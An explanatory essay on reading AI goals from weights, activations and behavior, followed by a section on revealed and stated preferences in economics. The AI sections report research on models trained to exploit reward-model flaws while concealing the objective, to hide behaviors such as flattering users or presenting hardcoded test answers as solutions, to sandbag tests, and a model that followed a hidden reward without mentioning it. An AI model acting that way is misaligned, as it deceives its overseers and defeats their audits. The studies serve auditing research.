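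Claude did manage some impressive calculations. Ahmed had stopped training one network after only three updates. This type of network keeps running averages that start at 1 and retain 90 percent of their old value at each update. Claude found averages near 0.9³ = 0.729 and inferred that there had been about three updates.

Claude was much less reliable at identifying what the images showed. It described a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.57 percent accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs. It correctly found a "dark green" feature that favors output 4, but concluded that this output meant frogs, when it meant trees. It also mistook three networks that classify fast food for CIFAR-10 networks. When Ahmed scrambled the weights of a CIFAR-10 network, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though its confidence fell to 45 percent.

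### How much came from the weights

One way to separate reading from prior knowledge is to compare Claude with someone who never looks at the weights and gives the same answer every time.

| Kundu's question | Claude's correct answers | Best possible score for one repeated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which Atari game? | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Which control task, first shape? | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Which control task, second shape? | 6 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
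| Which language? | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Only the Atari result is far above this baseline, and Claude reached it by combining the weights with memory maps that other people had published. The result still has value, since an anatomist also needs to know which nerve comes from the eye. But the method should work best for networks whose inputs someone has already documented, and worst for unfamiliar systems.

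Newer models may do better. Kundu and Ahmed both used Claude Opus 5.5. *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Downes, 2026) quotes the blogger Lex Toumbourou as finding that Claude Fable 5.2 performed much better in similar tests. Since the weights contain the network's whole computation, a better model might be able to trace features from input to output and guess less.

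Fixing a network by editing its weights is only limited evidence of having read them well. Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra had improved a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by changing 0.016 percent of its weights. The model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and the edit raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. According to Kundu, Astra traced the repetition to two layers in the middle of the network. Claude, working on the same model, changed the output end instead, partly by making the word "Wait" less likely, and raised the score from 6.7 to 58.1 percent. About a third of Claude's improvement came from a change equivalent to sampling at a higher temperature. Because two different edits worked, neither establishes a unique cause of the repetition. Both Astra and Claude also learned that the model was looping from its behavior, by running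 it on practice problems.

### From training task to value

Identifying a network's training task, even without error, would not establish what the network values. Langosco and colleagues' agent was trained on CoinRun but ignored coins that had been moved. "CoinRun" would have been the correct training task for this agent, but it would have suggested the wrong goal. It would also have been correct for the agents that did learn to pursue coins.

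The sycophancy test is more informative about whether dispositions can be read from weights, because both models in a pair were trained on the same questions and differed only in disposition. Rajcic and Søgaard's 1,000 linear networks had learned different tasks, so even a classifier that succeeded on them might have learned only to identify which data each network was trained on.

Kundu's repair experiment shows how a description of the policy can be more useful than the name of the task. The experiment used a network for LunarLander, a game in which the player should land a spacecraft between two flags. Kundu had deliberately trained the network with a reward that did not penalize hovering and penalized coming to rest as much as crashing. In 1,024 test episodes, the spacecraft never landed between the flags. A reader who knew only that the network was trained on LunarLander would have expected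 it to try to land.

Claude received this network's weights, the game's source code and a recording of one episode. In all five attempts, it concluded that the network holds its vertical speed at zero and barely responds to height. Kundu confirmed this from the output scores. A one-unit change in vertical speed shifted the network's preference for firing the main engine by 27.7, while a one-unit change in height shifted it by only 2.0. "Keep vertical speed at zero" describes something the network steers toward and, unlike the name of the game, lets a reader correctly predict that the spacecraft will hover. But the recording already showed the spacecraft hovering, so the weights mainly helped Claude explain behavior it had seen. No attempt identified the reward behind the hovering, and Kundu says the material provided made that impossible.

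## Searching for goals inside a running network

Claude had a recording of the hovering spacecraft's flight as well as the network's weights. Many researchers also record a network's activations while it acts. Activations fall between static structure and behavior as evidence, because they can differ between two networks that give the same answer but still depend on an input that somebody has to choose. If a network that steers a mouse toward cheese also steers it toward cats, its activations in mazes that contain only cheese may not show this.

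### Probing and steering

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the maze network represents where the mouse is heading. The researcher runs the network on many mazes and each time records the activations of one layer as a list of numbers, h. The researcher labels each recording 1 if the mouse then went to the cheese and 0 if it went to the corner. The next step is to train a linear probe, which means finding a list of weights w and a constant b for which w·h + b is positive when the label is 1 and negative when it is 0. The researcher then tests the probe on mazes that were not used to train it.

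A probe can pass this check even if the network has no goal. When the cheese is two squares from the mouse, anyone who sees the maze can guess where the mouse will go, and the activations preserve much of the network's input. Researchers therefore train a baseline probe on the raw input to find out whether the network has added anything. A flexible, non-linear probe can also compute the answer from information in the activations, even if the network never did.

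A probe may also find information that the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ for the direction of the cheese and h₂ for the direction of the corner, and the next layer computes 0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂. A probe can read the direction of the cheese perfectly from h₁, but the network always heads for the corner.

Steering tests whether an activation affects what the network does. The researcher replaces h with h + αv partway through a forward pass and lets the remaining layers run. The vector v may be a probe's weights, or the average activation on one set of inputs minus the average on another, and α sets the strength. In the example, changing h₁ has no effect and changing h₂ redirects the mouse. Mini and colleagues partly redirected the real maze network by changing activations that track the position of the cheese. Even successful steering can mislead, because a large α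 can push activations to values they never reach in ordinary use, and the network may then respond to something that doesn't normally guide it.

### Transplanting a goal in Craftax

*Searching for Goals* reports an attempt to find and change the goals of an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. The player earns rewards for achievements such as gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. The researchers trained a transformer with about 5 million weights for a billion steps of the game. They then trained linear probes to predict goals they thought the agent might be pursuing.

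The probes were highly accurate, but so were baseline probes trained only on the raw observations. A player's surroundings and inventory often make the best next step obvious, so a probe can predict the agent's likely goal without detecting a goal inside the agent. Using the probes' weights as steering vectors didn't make the agent pursue anything else. The researchers attribute this to the agent having no explicit representation of its current goal, which would leave the vectors nothing to change. Alternatively, the agent might represent its goal in a way that linear probes can't detect.

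They had more success with the weights. They trained the agent for another 50 million steps under a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and penalized changes to its weights. Then they copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights, or 0.01 to 1 percent, made the original agent do as well on the new task as the fine-tuned one. They measured performance by the average total reward per episode over 1,000 episodes, scaled so that the unaltered agent scores 0. With 1 percent of the weights copied, agents began killing cows, making torches or building bridges across water.

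Changing a goal this way doesn't show that anyone has located it, because changing weights can redirect an agent even if those weights don't store its goal. The penalty pushed the fine-tuning to change as little as possible, so the small number of weights shows that a small change can redirect the agent, not that the agent stores its goal compactly. The researchers found these weights by rewarding the new behavior, and didn't learn from them what the original agent's goal was.

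The researchers found separate sets of weights tied to particular tasks. If the agent kept its goal in one place, a researcher should be able to redirect it to any target by changing the same few weights. They describe what they changed as reflexes. Fine-tuning the agent to gather coal, for example, may only strengthen habits that already helped it gather coal. Other agents may work differently, since researchers have found that another game-playing network plans by searching many moves ahead.

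### A language model's map and its moves

Arghal and colleagues looked for evidence of goals in both the behavior and the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, the model that sometimes picked up a useless key on its way to the goal square. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. The table shows its results on grids with keys, in about 100 runs of each.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
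|---|---|---|
| Key needed to open a door | 100% | 100% |
| Useless key, no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths, no key | 75.5% | – |

The model always succeeded when it needed the key. A useless key on one of two paths seems to have lowered its success rate slightly, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance. On grids without keys, rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model is attracted to keys because it learned in training to associate them with progress in games.

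To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations at the last three tokens before it began to reason. A non-linear probe used these activations and a square's coordinates to predict whether the square held the model, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produced a map. The probe was right about roughly 70 percent of squares, compared with only 20 to 39 percent for a linear probe, depending on the size of the grid. On average, the maps placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but on large grids they often missed the exact square. The prompt contained the whole grid, so a program that read it could have drawn a perfect map. The probe shows that a rough copy of the grid had reached the tokens just before the reasoning.

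A step away from the goal may be sensible if the model represents the goal in the wrong place, even though it looks like a failure to pursue the goal when judged by behavior alone. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on the maps decoded from the model's activations. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded map. The share was 88.4 percent on grids with few walls and 37.4 percent in mazes. They conclude that inaccurate maps explain many of the failures better than a lack of goal-directedness does.

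This figure needs a baseline, though. When the goal lies diagonally across an open floor, two of the four possible moves are correct, so many mistakes would count as correct even on a map with the goal in a random place. The maps also fit the model's moves slightly worse than the real grid did, with 82.5 percent of all moves correct on the map and about 87 percent correct on the grid. The model probably uses information that the probe missed.

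After the model had reasoned, its activations contained less readable information about the grid and more about the next move. The maps' accuracy fell from 75 to 60 percent, while a decoder's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent. Before the reasoning, the decoder got all of the next five moves right 7.3 percent of the time, against about 0.1 percent for random guesses. That is some evidence of a plan, although guessing that the model would keep moving in one direction might also beat random guesses.

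Arghal and colleagues also tested whether these representations affect what the model does. They took activations from a run in which the goal or the model was on a different square and inserted them into the original run. Replacing the activations in a single layer had no effect at the kind of tokens where they had decoded a map with probes. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move.

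### Confidence is not desire

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) had more success with steering, but they did not find a value in the sense of something an agent favors. They searched Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba, for something similar to value in reinforcement learning, which is the total future reward an agent can expect from a situation.

The researchers used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash," and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took a paragraph the player wrote just after discovering the rule and found the point where it first satisfied the rule. They subtracted the average activation before that point from the average after it, and called the resulting direction the value axis. Positions along this axis also separated the text before success from the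 text after it for 25 new rules.

When Jiang and colleagues steered Qwen toward the high end of the axis, it corrected itself less often on math problems and wrote fewer explanatory comments in its code. Steering it toward the low end had the opposite effects. Among questions from ordinary users, requests to extract a figure from a passage scored highest, and questions such as whether Taiwan is part of China scored among the lowest. A high score can reflect confidence in doing a task well rather than a desire to do it, so these scores don't show that Qwen cares more about extracting figures than about Taiwan.

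An experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports this reading. They trained 50 copies of Qwen to pick a particular word from a list. The preferred word then scored highest on the axis in 36.2 percent of trials, up from 21 percent before training, so the models seem to have become more confident after choosing it. But raising the score of a word in the user's list did not make a model choose that word more often. Jiang and colleagues take the axis to reflect the model's confidence in its own course rather than how desirable the word is.

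They suggest that the axis could still help measure a model's goals. For that, an observer would have to work out what counts as success for the model. A high estimate of success also may not indicate a goal, as with the CoinRun agent's critic.

### A model trained to hide its objective

Unlike the researchers in these studies, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal a goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they tested whether investigators could discover an objective that the model would not admit to. Companies often train a language model with the help of a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate each reply. Reward models have flaws, and a language model can earn high scores by exploiting them. Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the objective of exploiting these flaws.

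*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of the model's training. First, the model learned from invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences while hiding why.

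The five remaining preferences help distinguish an objective from a collection of habits. A model that aims to please reward models would be more likely to act on those five than a model that had only learned 47 habits. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Rewarding it for acting on most of the preferences also made it act more often on five they had held back.

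Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways and examining its activations with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks each activation down into a few items from a long list of features, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate them. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

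One of the unusual prompts had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, in case its training had taught it secrecy only in its usual role. This revealed something about reward models' flaws in 1.2 percent of samples. The rate was 11.4 percent when the model continued a text about an assistant with strange habits. Neither method worked on the Llama version.

The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. Later work suggests that the data mattered a lot. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same problem to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its activations. The agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, or 42 percent when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Fraser-Taliente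 and colleagues recount that such agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained without them. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the documents.

### Turning activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with a tool whose training data did not include the invented documents. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the model being studied. One part turns an activation h into a short text, and the other turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small, so the text has to capture much of the information in the activation. Because a small distance doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, the researchers first train both parts on ordinary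 summaries.

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI agent with this tool found the hidden objective in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without any of the model's training data. Without the tool, it succeeded in less than 3 percent, even when it had other tools for examining activations. In a typical success, the agent got the model to do something odd, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then read the tool's explanations of the model's activations, which described the behavior as a case of known reward model biases.

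This is good evidence that an auditor can sometimes read a planted objective from activations. But the tool starts as a copy of a model trained on the invented documents, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than the activation it was describing. The choice of layer also mattered, since a version of the tool for a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. The tool's explanations often contain invented details, so the researchers trusted themes that recur over several tokens more than single claims. When an agent could search only the data from the first stage of training, it often found the Oxford study almost immediately by looking up "reward model," and the tool gave it no further advantage.

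The same tool can steer a model. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change had less effect. Its answer therefore seems to have depended on a representation of which numbers earn a reward. In Davidson's terms, the experiment changed the belief behind the action but not the pro attitude, and the researchers did not locate whatever made the reward matter to the model.

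### Auditing with and without access to internals

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared methods for uncovering many different secrets. They trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying knowledge of it. Reading activations helped an auditor guess the secrets, but the most effective methods needed no access to activations. In one of them, the auditor started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue.

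*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. It also trained them not to confess. An AI investigator could talk to each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behavior. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. With a helper that wrote many openings for the model to continue, the investigator succeeded in 58.0 percent. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 44 percent for the best method that used activations. Steering the models toward honesty lowered the investigator's success to 22.3 percent, because the models often confessed to faults they did not have.

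Despite these results, activations may contain enough information. In some models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the investigator's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, although the best behavioral tools reached 15. Other models presented fixed answers to programming tests as complete solutions. The autoencoder pointed to features for programming problems in these models, but the investigator failed to use this clue, asked general questions about puzzles, and missed the behavior.

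Behavioral methods may also do well because many of these models readily reveal their planted behavior. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes similar audits of models with planted biases. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often an auditor without access to internals discovered it, with a correlation of 0.79. The hardest models to audit in *AuditBench* learned their behavior from examples, and their training directly penalized confessions. On these models, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

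Shenoy and colleagues extended Diff Interpretation Tuning, the method that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. They trained one set of extra weights on hundreds of copies of a model, which had varied, known behaviors. An investigator that could read the descriptions succeeded in 59 percent of the *AuditBench* runs, about as often as with the best behavioral tool. *WaXup* (2026) describes a refinement that further improved such self-reports.

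On the Llama version of Marks and colleagues' model, the extra weights brought out 16 of the 52 preferences, compared with 2 without them. But the model never stated that it was trying to please reward models. An auditor would still have to infer the objective from a list of behaviors, and other objectives might fit the same list. *Did you lie?* (2026) suggests that this model may not be able to report its objective. If so, even an honest answer would not reveal it.

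When researchers already know the answer, it can be hard to tell how much the internals contributed. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports that the planted objective could be identified from internal features in all six runs. But for one objective, promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, the activations came from conversations in which the model was already promoting it, so anyone who read the conversations could also have noticed the objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a search for models that deliberately did badly on tests. Several methods that use internals looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were underperforming. They warn that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked in the original search.

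Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used their tool on a problem that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the explanations of its activations repeatedly suggested that the user was really a Russian speaker, long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found questions that had been translated into English while their answers were still in the original language. This supported the explanations, though they concerned a mistaken belief about the user rather than a goal.

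## What people say they prefer and what they choose

Brain scans reveal little about what a particular person values, so researchers who study preferences rely on behavior. They can ask people what they want or watch what they choose. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more, because people can say they would pay $20 for something without having to pay it. But a choice also depends on what the person believes and on how someone else has arranged the options.

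### Working out preferences from purchases

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of utility, a quantity that people supposedly get from what they consume and that nobody knew how to measure. According to Beck's *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), he wanted to derive the theory of demand from observable choices alone. On his approach, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. His weak axiom requires these choices to be consistent, so a shopper who buys basket x when y is affordable should never buy y when x is affordable.

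Suppose a shopper buys tea and coffee on two visits to a store.

| Visit | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Packets bought | Cost | Cost of the other visit's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 tea, 4 coffee | $10 | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 tea, 2 coffee | $10 | $8 |

On the first visit, the shopper could have bought 4 packets of tea and 2 of coffee for $8 but spent $10 on the basket with more coffee. On the second visit, the shopper could have bought the basket with more coffee for $8 but spent $10 on the one with more tea. The two purchases reveal contradictory preferences, so they violate the weak axiom.

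The weak axiom compares only two baskets at a time. A shopper can therefore satisfy it while buying A when B was affordable, B when C was affordable, and C when A was affordable, provided that no two of these purchases contradict each other directly. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out such cycles of any length.

Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to get from a finite list of purchases to a utility function. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain his theorem. It says that a utility function that rises with the amount of every good can explain the purchases exactly when they contain no circle in which at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the one bought. To find such a function, one looks for a utility uₜ for each basket xₜ and a positive number λₜ, roughly the value of an extra dollar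 on that visit, such that for every pair of visits s and t

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ),

where pₜ·x is the cost of basket x at the prices on visit t. For the tea and coffee, the cost difference is 8 − 10 = −2 both times, so the conditions are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible because both λs are positive.

A shopper who bought more of whichever drink was cheaper would pass. Say the shopper bought 6 packets of tea and 2 of coffee on the first visit, then 2 of tea and 6 of coffee on the second. Each basket cost $10 and would have cost $14 on the other visit. These choices fit a utility function equal to the smaller of t + 2c and 2t + c, where t and c are the numbers of packets of tea and coffee. Both baskets score 10, and no basket the shopper could have bought for $10 on either visit scores higher.

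Other functions that fit these purchases rank one basket above the other, in either order, because the shopper never had a chance to choose between them. Economists usually find many utility functions that fit the same choices, just as an observer looking for a reward function usually finds many that fit the same behavior. Beck notes that a program that began as an attempt to eliminate utility ended up producing tools for deriving it. Economists now routinely estimate a utility function from observed choices and use it to predict new ones.

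### What an inconsistency shows

The contradictory purchases rule out one hypothesis, that the shopper was maximizing a single, unchanging utility function that depended only on the amounts of tea and coffee and rose with both. The assumption that more is better is essential because, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function (the counterpart of zero reward) would otherwise fit any purchases.

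The shopper may still have been rational. They bought more of whichever drink was more expensive, perhaps because they took a high price as a sign of quality. A guest who loves coffee may have been staying during the first visit, or the shopper's tastes may have changed. The contradiction may also be too small to matter. Afriat later proposed measuring inconsistency by the share of the budget that seems wasted, which here is 20 percent, because the shopper spent $10 when the rejected basket cost $8.

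Amartya Sen makes a more radical objection in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). He argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, retell his example of a guest at a dinner party. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small one, the guest takes the small one. These choices contradict each other if the guest is ranking apples, but make sense if the guest thinks it rude to take the biggest.

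An economist could restore consistency by treating "a medium apple when a larger one is available" and "a medium apple when it is the largest" as different options. But the same method would make anyone consistent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman writes in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that even someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x becomes consistent if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different things. He cites John Broome's solution, which is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. This seems right, but it requires a judgment about what is rational, which we can't get from choices alone.

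### Is a preference a choice or a state of mind?

The strongest recent defense of relying on choices is "The Case for Mindless Economics" by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, which first circulated in 2005. Dietrich and List find three claims in it: that economists should test their theories only against people's choices, that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of something.

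Gul and Pesendorfer reason that economists built their models to explain choices. Data on choices can therefore decide between models that predict different choices, and economists have no need to decide between models that predict the same ones. Relying on choices also lets economists avoid disputes about how people make decisions and apply one theory to shoppers, companies and animals. Gul and Pesendorfer do not deny that research on psychology and the brain can be useful in economics, as Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) points out.

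Dietrich and List reply that the evidence for a theory is different from what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. In the same way, an economist could accept only choices as evidence and still believe that preferences are mental states that cause choices. Dietrich and List think economists should believe this, because economists' best theories of decision-making refer to preferences much as physicists' best theories refer to electrons.

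They count a state as a preference because it motivates action, whatever it is made of, so they do not conclude that economists should look for preferences in the brain. Beck notes that this view keeps the practical advantages of relying on choices, since economists can describe what a preference does without knowing how the brain produces it.

The comparison with electrons is not fully convincing, because a utility function could appear in every economic model just as a convenient summary of choices. The dinner guest gives a better reason to look beyond choices. The guest may care about good manners or may only want the host's approval. Either motive explains both choices at dinner, but the two would probably lead to different choices when nobody is watching. A defender of Gul and Pesendorfer can answer that a choice made alone is still a choice. That is reasonable if a preference is a disposition,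 but it leaves the problem of explanation that Beck discusses. If preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, the preference cannot explain why someone chose it.

Sen raised a related complaint in "Rational Fools" (1977). In the passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes, he objects that economists expect a single ranking to describe a person's choices, interests, welfare and idea of what should be done. He writes that someone who never distinguishes between these "must be a bit of a fool." A parent who gives up a career to care for a sick child may rank the options one way by personal welfare and the opposite way by duty, and the choice alone does not show which ranking the parent followed.

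### Romeo's false belief

Hausman uses the end of *Romeo and Juliet* to show why choices reveal preferences only if we know what the chooser believes. Romeo finds Juliet in a tomb, believes she is dead, and drinks poison. She has actually taken a potion that imitates death, so he could wait for her to wake and elope with her. If his choice defined his preference, he would prefer death to eloping with Juliet, which is plainly wrong.

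A preference in the economist's technical sense is a poor guide to what Romeo would do in other circumstances. An economist might reply that Romeo did prefer death in this sense, and Hausman remarks that he can't make inconsistent choices later, because he is dead. But this preference would lead us to expect him to drink the poison even if Juliet had sat up and greeted him.

Hausman also argues that economists do not use the word this way in practice. Hillary Clinton had proposed to shut down private prisons, and their shares rose sharply when Donald Trump won the 2016 election. To explain this, an economist has to say that investors wanted higher returns and believed that prisons would now be more profitable, even though nobody had offered them a direct choice between higher and lower returns.

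Some theorists define preference by what a person would choose if given the chance. Hausman imagines giving King Charles a blue button that keeps the United States in NATO and a red one that takes it out. Nobody can predict which button he would press without knowing what he thinks each one does. Hypothetical choices are also no easier to observe than preferences. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, says economists should abandon revealed preference.

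People can accept his argument and still infer preferences from everyday choices. A store manager who sees customers switch to a cheaper brand can safely conclude that they care about price, because the customers can read the labels. The inference becomes risky when people may misunderstand their options.

### How much people exaggerate in surveys

Statements have a different weakness because people tend to overstate what they would pay for something. Economists call this hypothetical bias.

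To measure the gap between what people say and what they do, experimenters might ask one group whether they would give $10 to plant trees, without collecting any money. They ask a second group the same question, but anyone who says yes has to pay. If 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second say yes, the ratio of hypothetical to actual support is 60/40 = 1.5. Other experiments ask people how much they would pay for an item. If people were charged whatever they offered, they would have a reason to offer too little, so many experiments use an auction in which the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders then gain nothing by bidding less than the item is worth to them.

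In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet analyzed 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3 on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found that the median ratio of hypothetical to actual value was only 1.35, using 83 observations from 28 studies. They included only studies that elicited both values by the same method. Otherwise, part of the difference might come from comparing different kinds of response, such as answers to a yes-or-no question and bids in an auction.

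The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a few studies found enormous ratios, which raise the average much more than the median. If five studies found ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 10, the median would be 1.35 but the average would be about 3. Choosing between the median and the average matters when correcting a survey. If the survey's true ratio is 1.35, dividing its answers by 3 would give only 45 percent of what people would actually pay.

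More recent analyses cover many more studies. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018) includes 131, and *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini et al., 2020) uses 462 observations from 87 studies. Kanya et al. (2019) report a pooled effect of 1.79 for studies that compared average amounts and 2.37 for those that compared percentages. Results varied widely from study to study, so there is no single number by which to divide what people say they would pay. Kanya et al. also warn that the hypothetical and actual surveys often differed in more than whether people had to pay.

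Actual payments can also misstate what people prefer. Someone who values a new public park at $50 may pay nothing toward it, hoping that others will. The payment then understates how much they value the park, and their survey answer may be closer to the truth.

### Preferences that choices cannot show

Many preferences never lead to a choice. Rubinstein and Salant point out that a person can prefer one season to another. Hausman gives the example of preferring that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. Many people also want a distant wilderness to survive although they will never visit it, so ticket sales don't measure how much they care. Researchers have to ask people about such preferences.

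The answers can be informative even if people shade them. Suppose half of a population prefers a wilderness to a mine, and the other half prefers the mine. Supporters of the wilderness say so 90 percent of the time, but because that answer sounds better, 30 percent of the mine's supporters give it too. The probability that someone who says "wilderness" really prefers it is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 percent,

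up from 50 percent before they answered. Someone who says "mine" means it with probability 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5 percent. The less flattering answer is the stronger evidence, because fewer people have a reason to fake it. An answer would tell a researcher nothing only if both groups were equally likely to give it.

Statements can also be too vague to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences uses the example of someone who prefers having a dog to having a cat. This may mean that the person would choose a dog and no cat over a cat and no dog or, if they already have a cat, that they would like to have both. The entry also reports the view that people construct their overall preferences only when someone elicits them. If so, surveys and stores both partly create the preferences that people express in them.

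### When choices misrepresent what people want

Even a real, well-informed choice can be a bad guide to what someone wants. In a 2008 paper, John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian distinguished the preferences that best explain people's choices from those that represent their true interests. They argued that the two are more likely to differ when people can accept a default, when the options are complex, when people have little experience with the decision, when marketers try to influence them, and when costs and benefits arrive at different times.

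In a 2001 study, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea measured the effect of a default at a large American company. Until April 1998, employees joined the company's retirement savings plan only if they signed up. After that, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out. By June 1999, 86 percent of the employees hired under the new rule were in the plan, compared with 49 percent of those hired in the year before the change, who had had longer to join. Most participants hired under the new rule also kept both the contribution rate and the investment fund the company had picked for them, a combination hardly any earlier employees had chosen.

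The two groups probably wanted similar things, with the default deciding whether more than a third of them joined the plan. Both groups could join or stay out, so someone who read preferences directly from their choices would conclude instead that most of the later employees wanted to save in the plan and about half of the earlier ones did not. Some employees may have put off the paperwork, while others may have taken the default as advice. If they took it as advice, it changed what they believed, as seeing Juliet's body changed what Romeo believed.

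Complexity can have a similar effect. Choi, Laibson and Madrian asked people to divide $10,000 among four funds that all tracked the same index of American stocks, and paid them according to how their investments performed. Since the funds held nearly the same stocks, the sensible choice was the fund with the lowest fees. Most people failed to minimize the fees, even when the researchers showed them the fees. They gave a lot of weight to each fund's return since it opened, which mainly depended on when it opened. Their choices don't show that they preferred to pay more for the same stocks.

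### Combining statements with choices

Surveys and purchases are subject to different errors, so one can sometimes correct the other. Suppose people say they would pay $30 a year for a river clean enough to swim in and $10 for one clean enough for boating. Nobody sells the swimming, so there are no purchases to compare with the $30, but people actually pay an average of $6 for boating on a similar river. If they exaggerate both amounts by the same factor, swimming is worth about 6 × 30/10 = $18. If they exaggerate more about swimming, this estimate is too high.

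Researchers who pool the two kinds of data also have to allow for differences in how widely the answers vary. The ratio of average values does not show this spread, so an addendum to Murphy and colleagues' analysis examines it in 23 studies.

Questions can also help separate preferences from beliefs. *Revealed Beliefs and the Marriage Market Return to Education* describes a survey that asked parents in the Indian state of Rajasthan about hypothetical choices for their daughters and varied how much information it gave about the future. If a question specifies whom a girl will marry, her parents' answer depends on how much they value schooling and that marriage. If it leaves the husband out, their answer also depends on how they think schooling will affect whom she marries. By comparing these answers, researchers can estimate both what parents want and what they expect, which are mixed together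 in real decisions about schooling.

Statements and choices can complement each other even when they conflict, as they do in retirement saving. In a survey by Choi, Laibson, Madrian and Andrew Metrick, 68 of every 100 employees said they saved too little. Of those 68, 24 planned to raise their contributions within two months, but only 3 had done so four months later. The choices alone suggest that the other 21 did not really want to save more, whereas the statements suggest that they did. People may also say they want to save more because saving sounds responsible.

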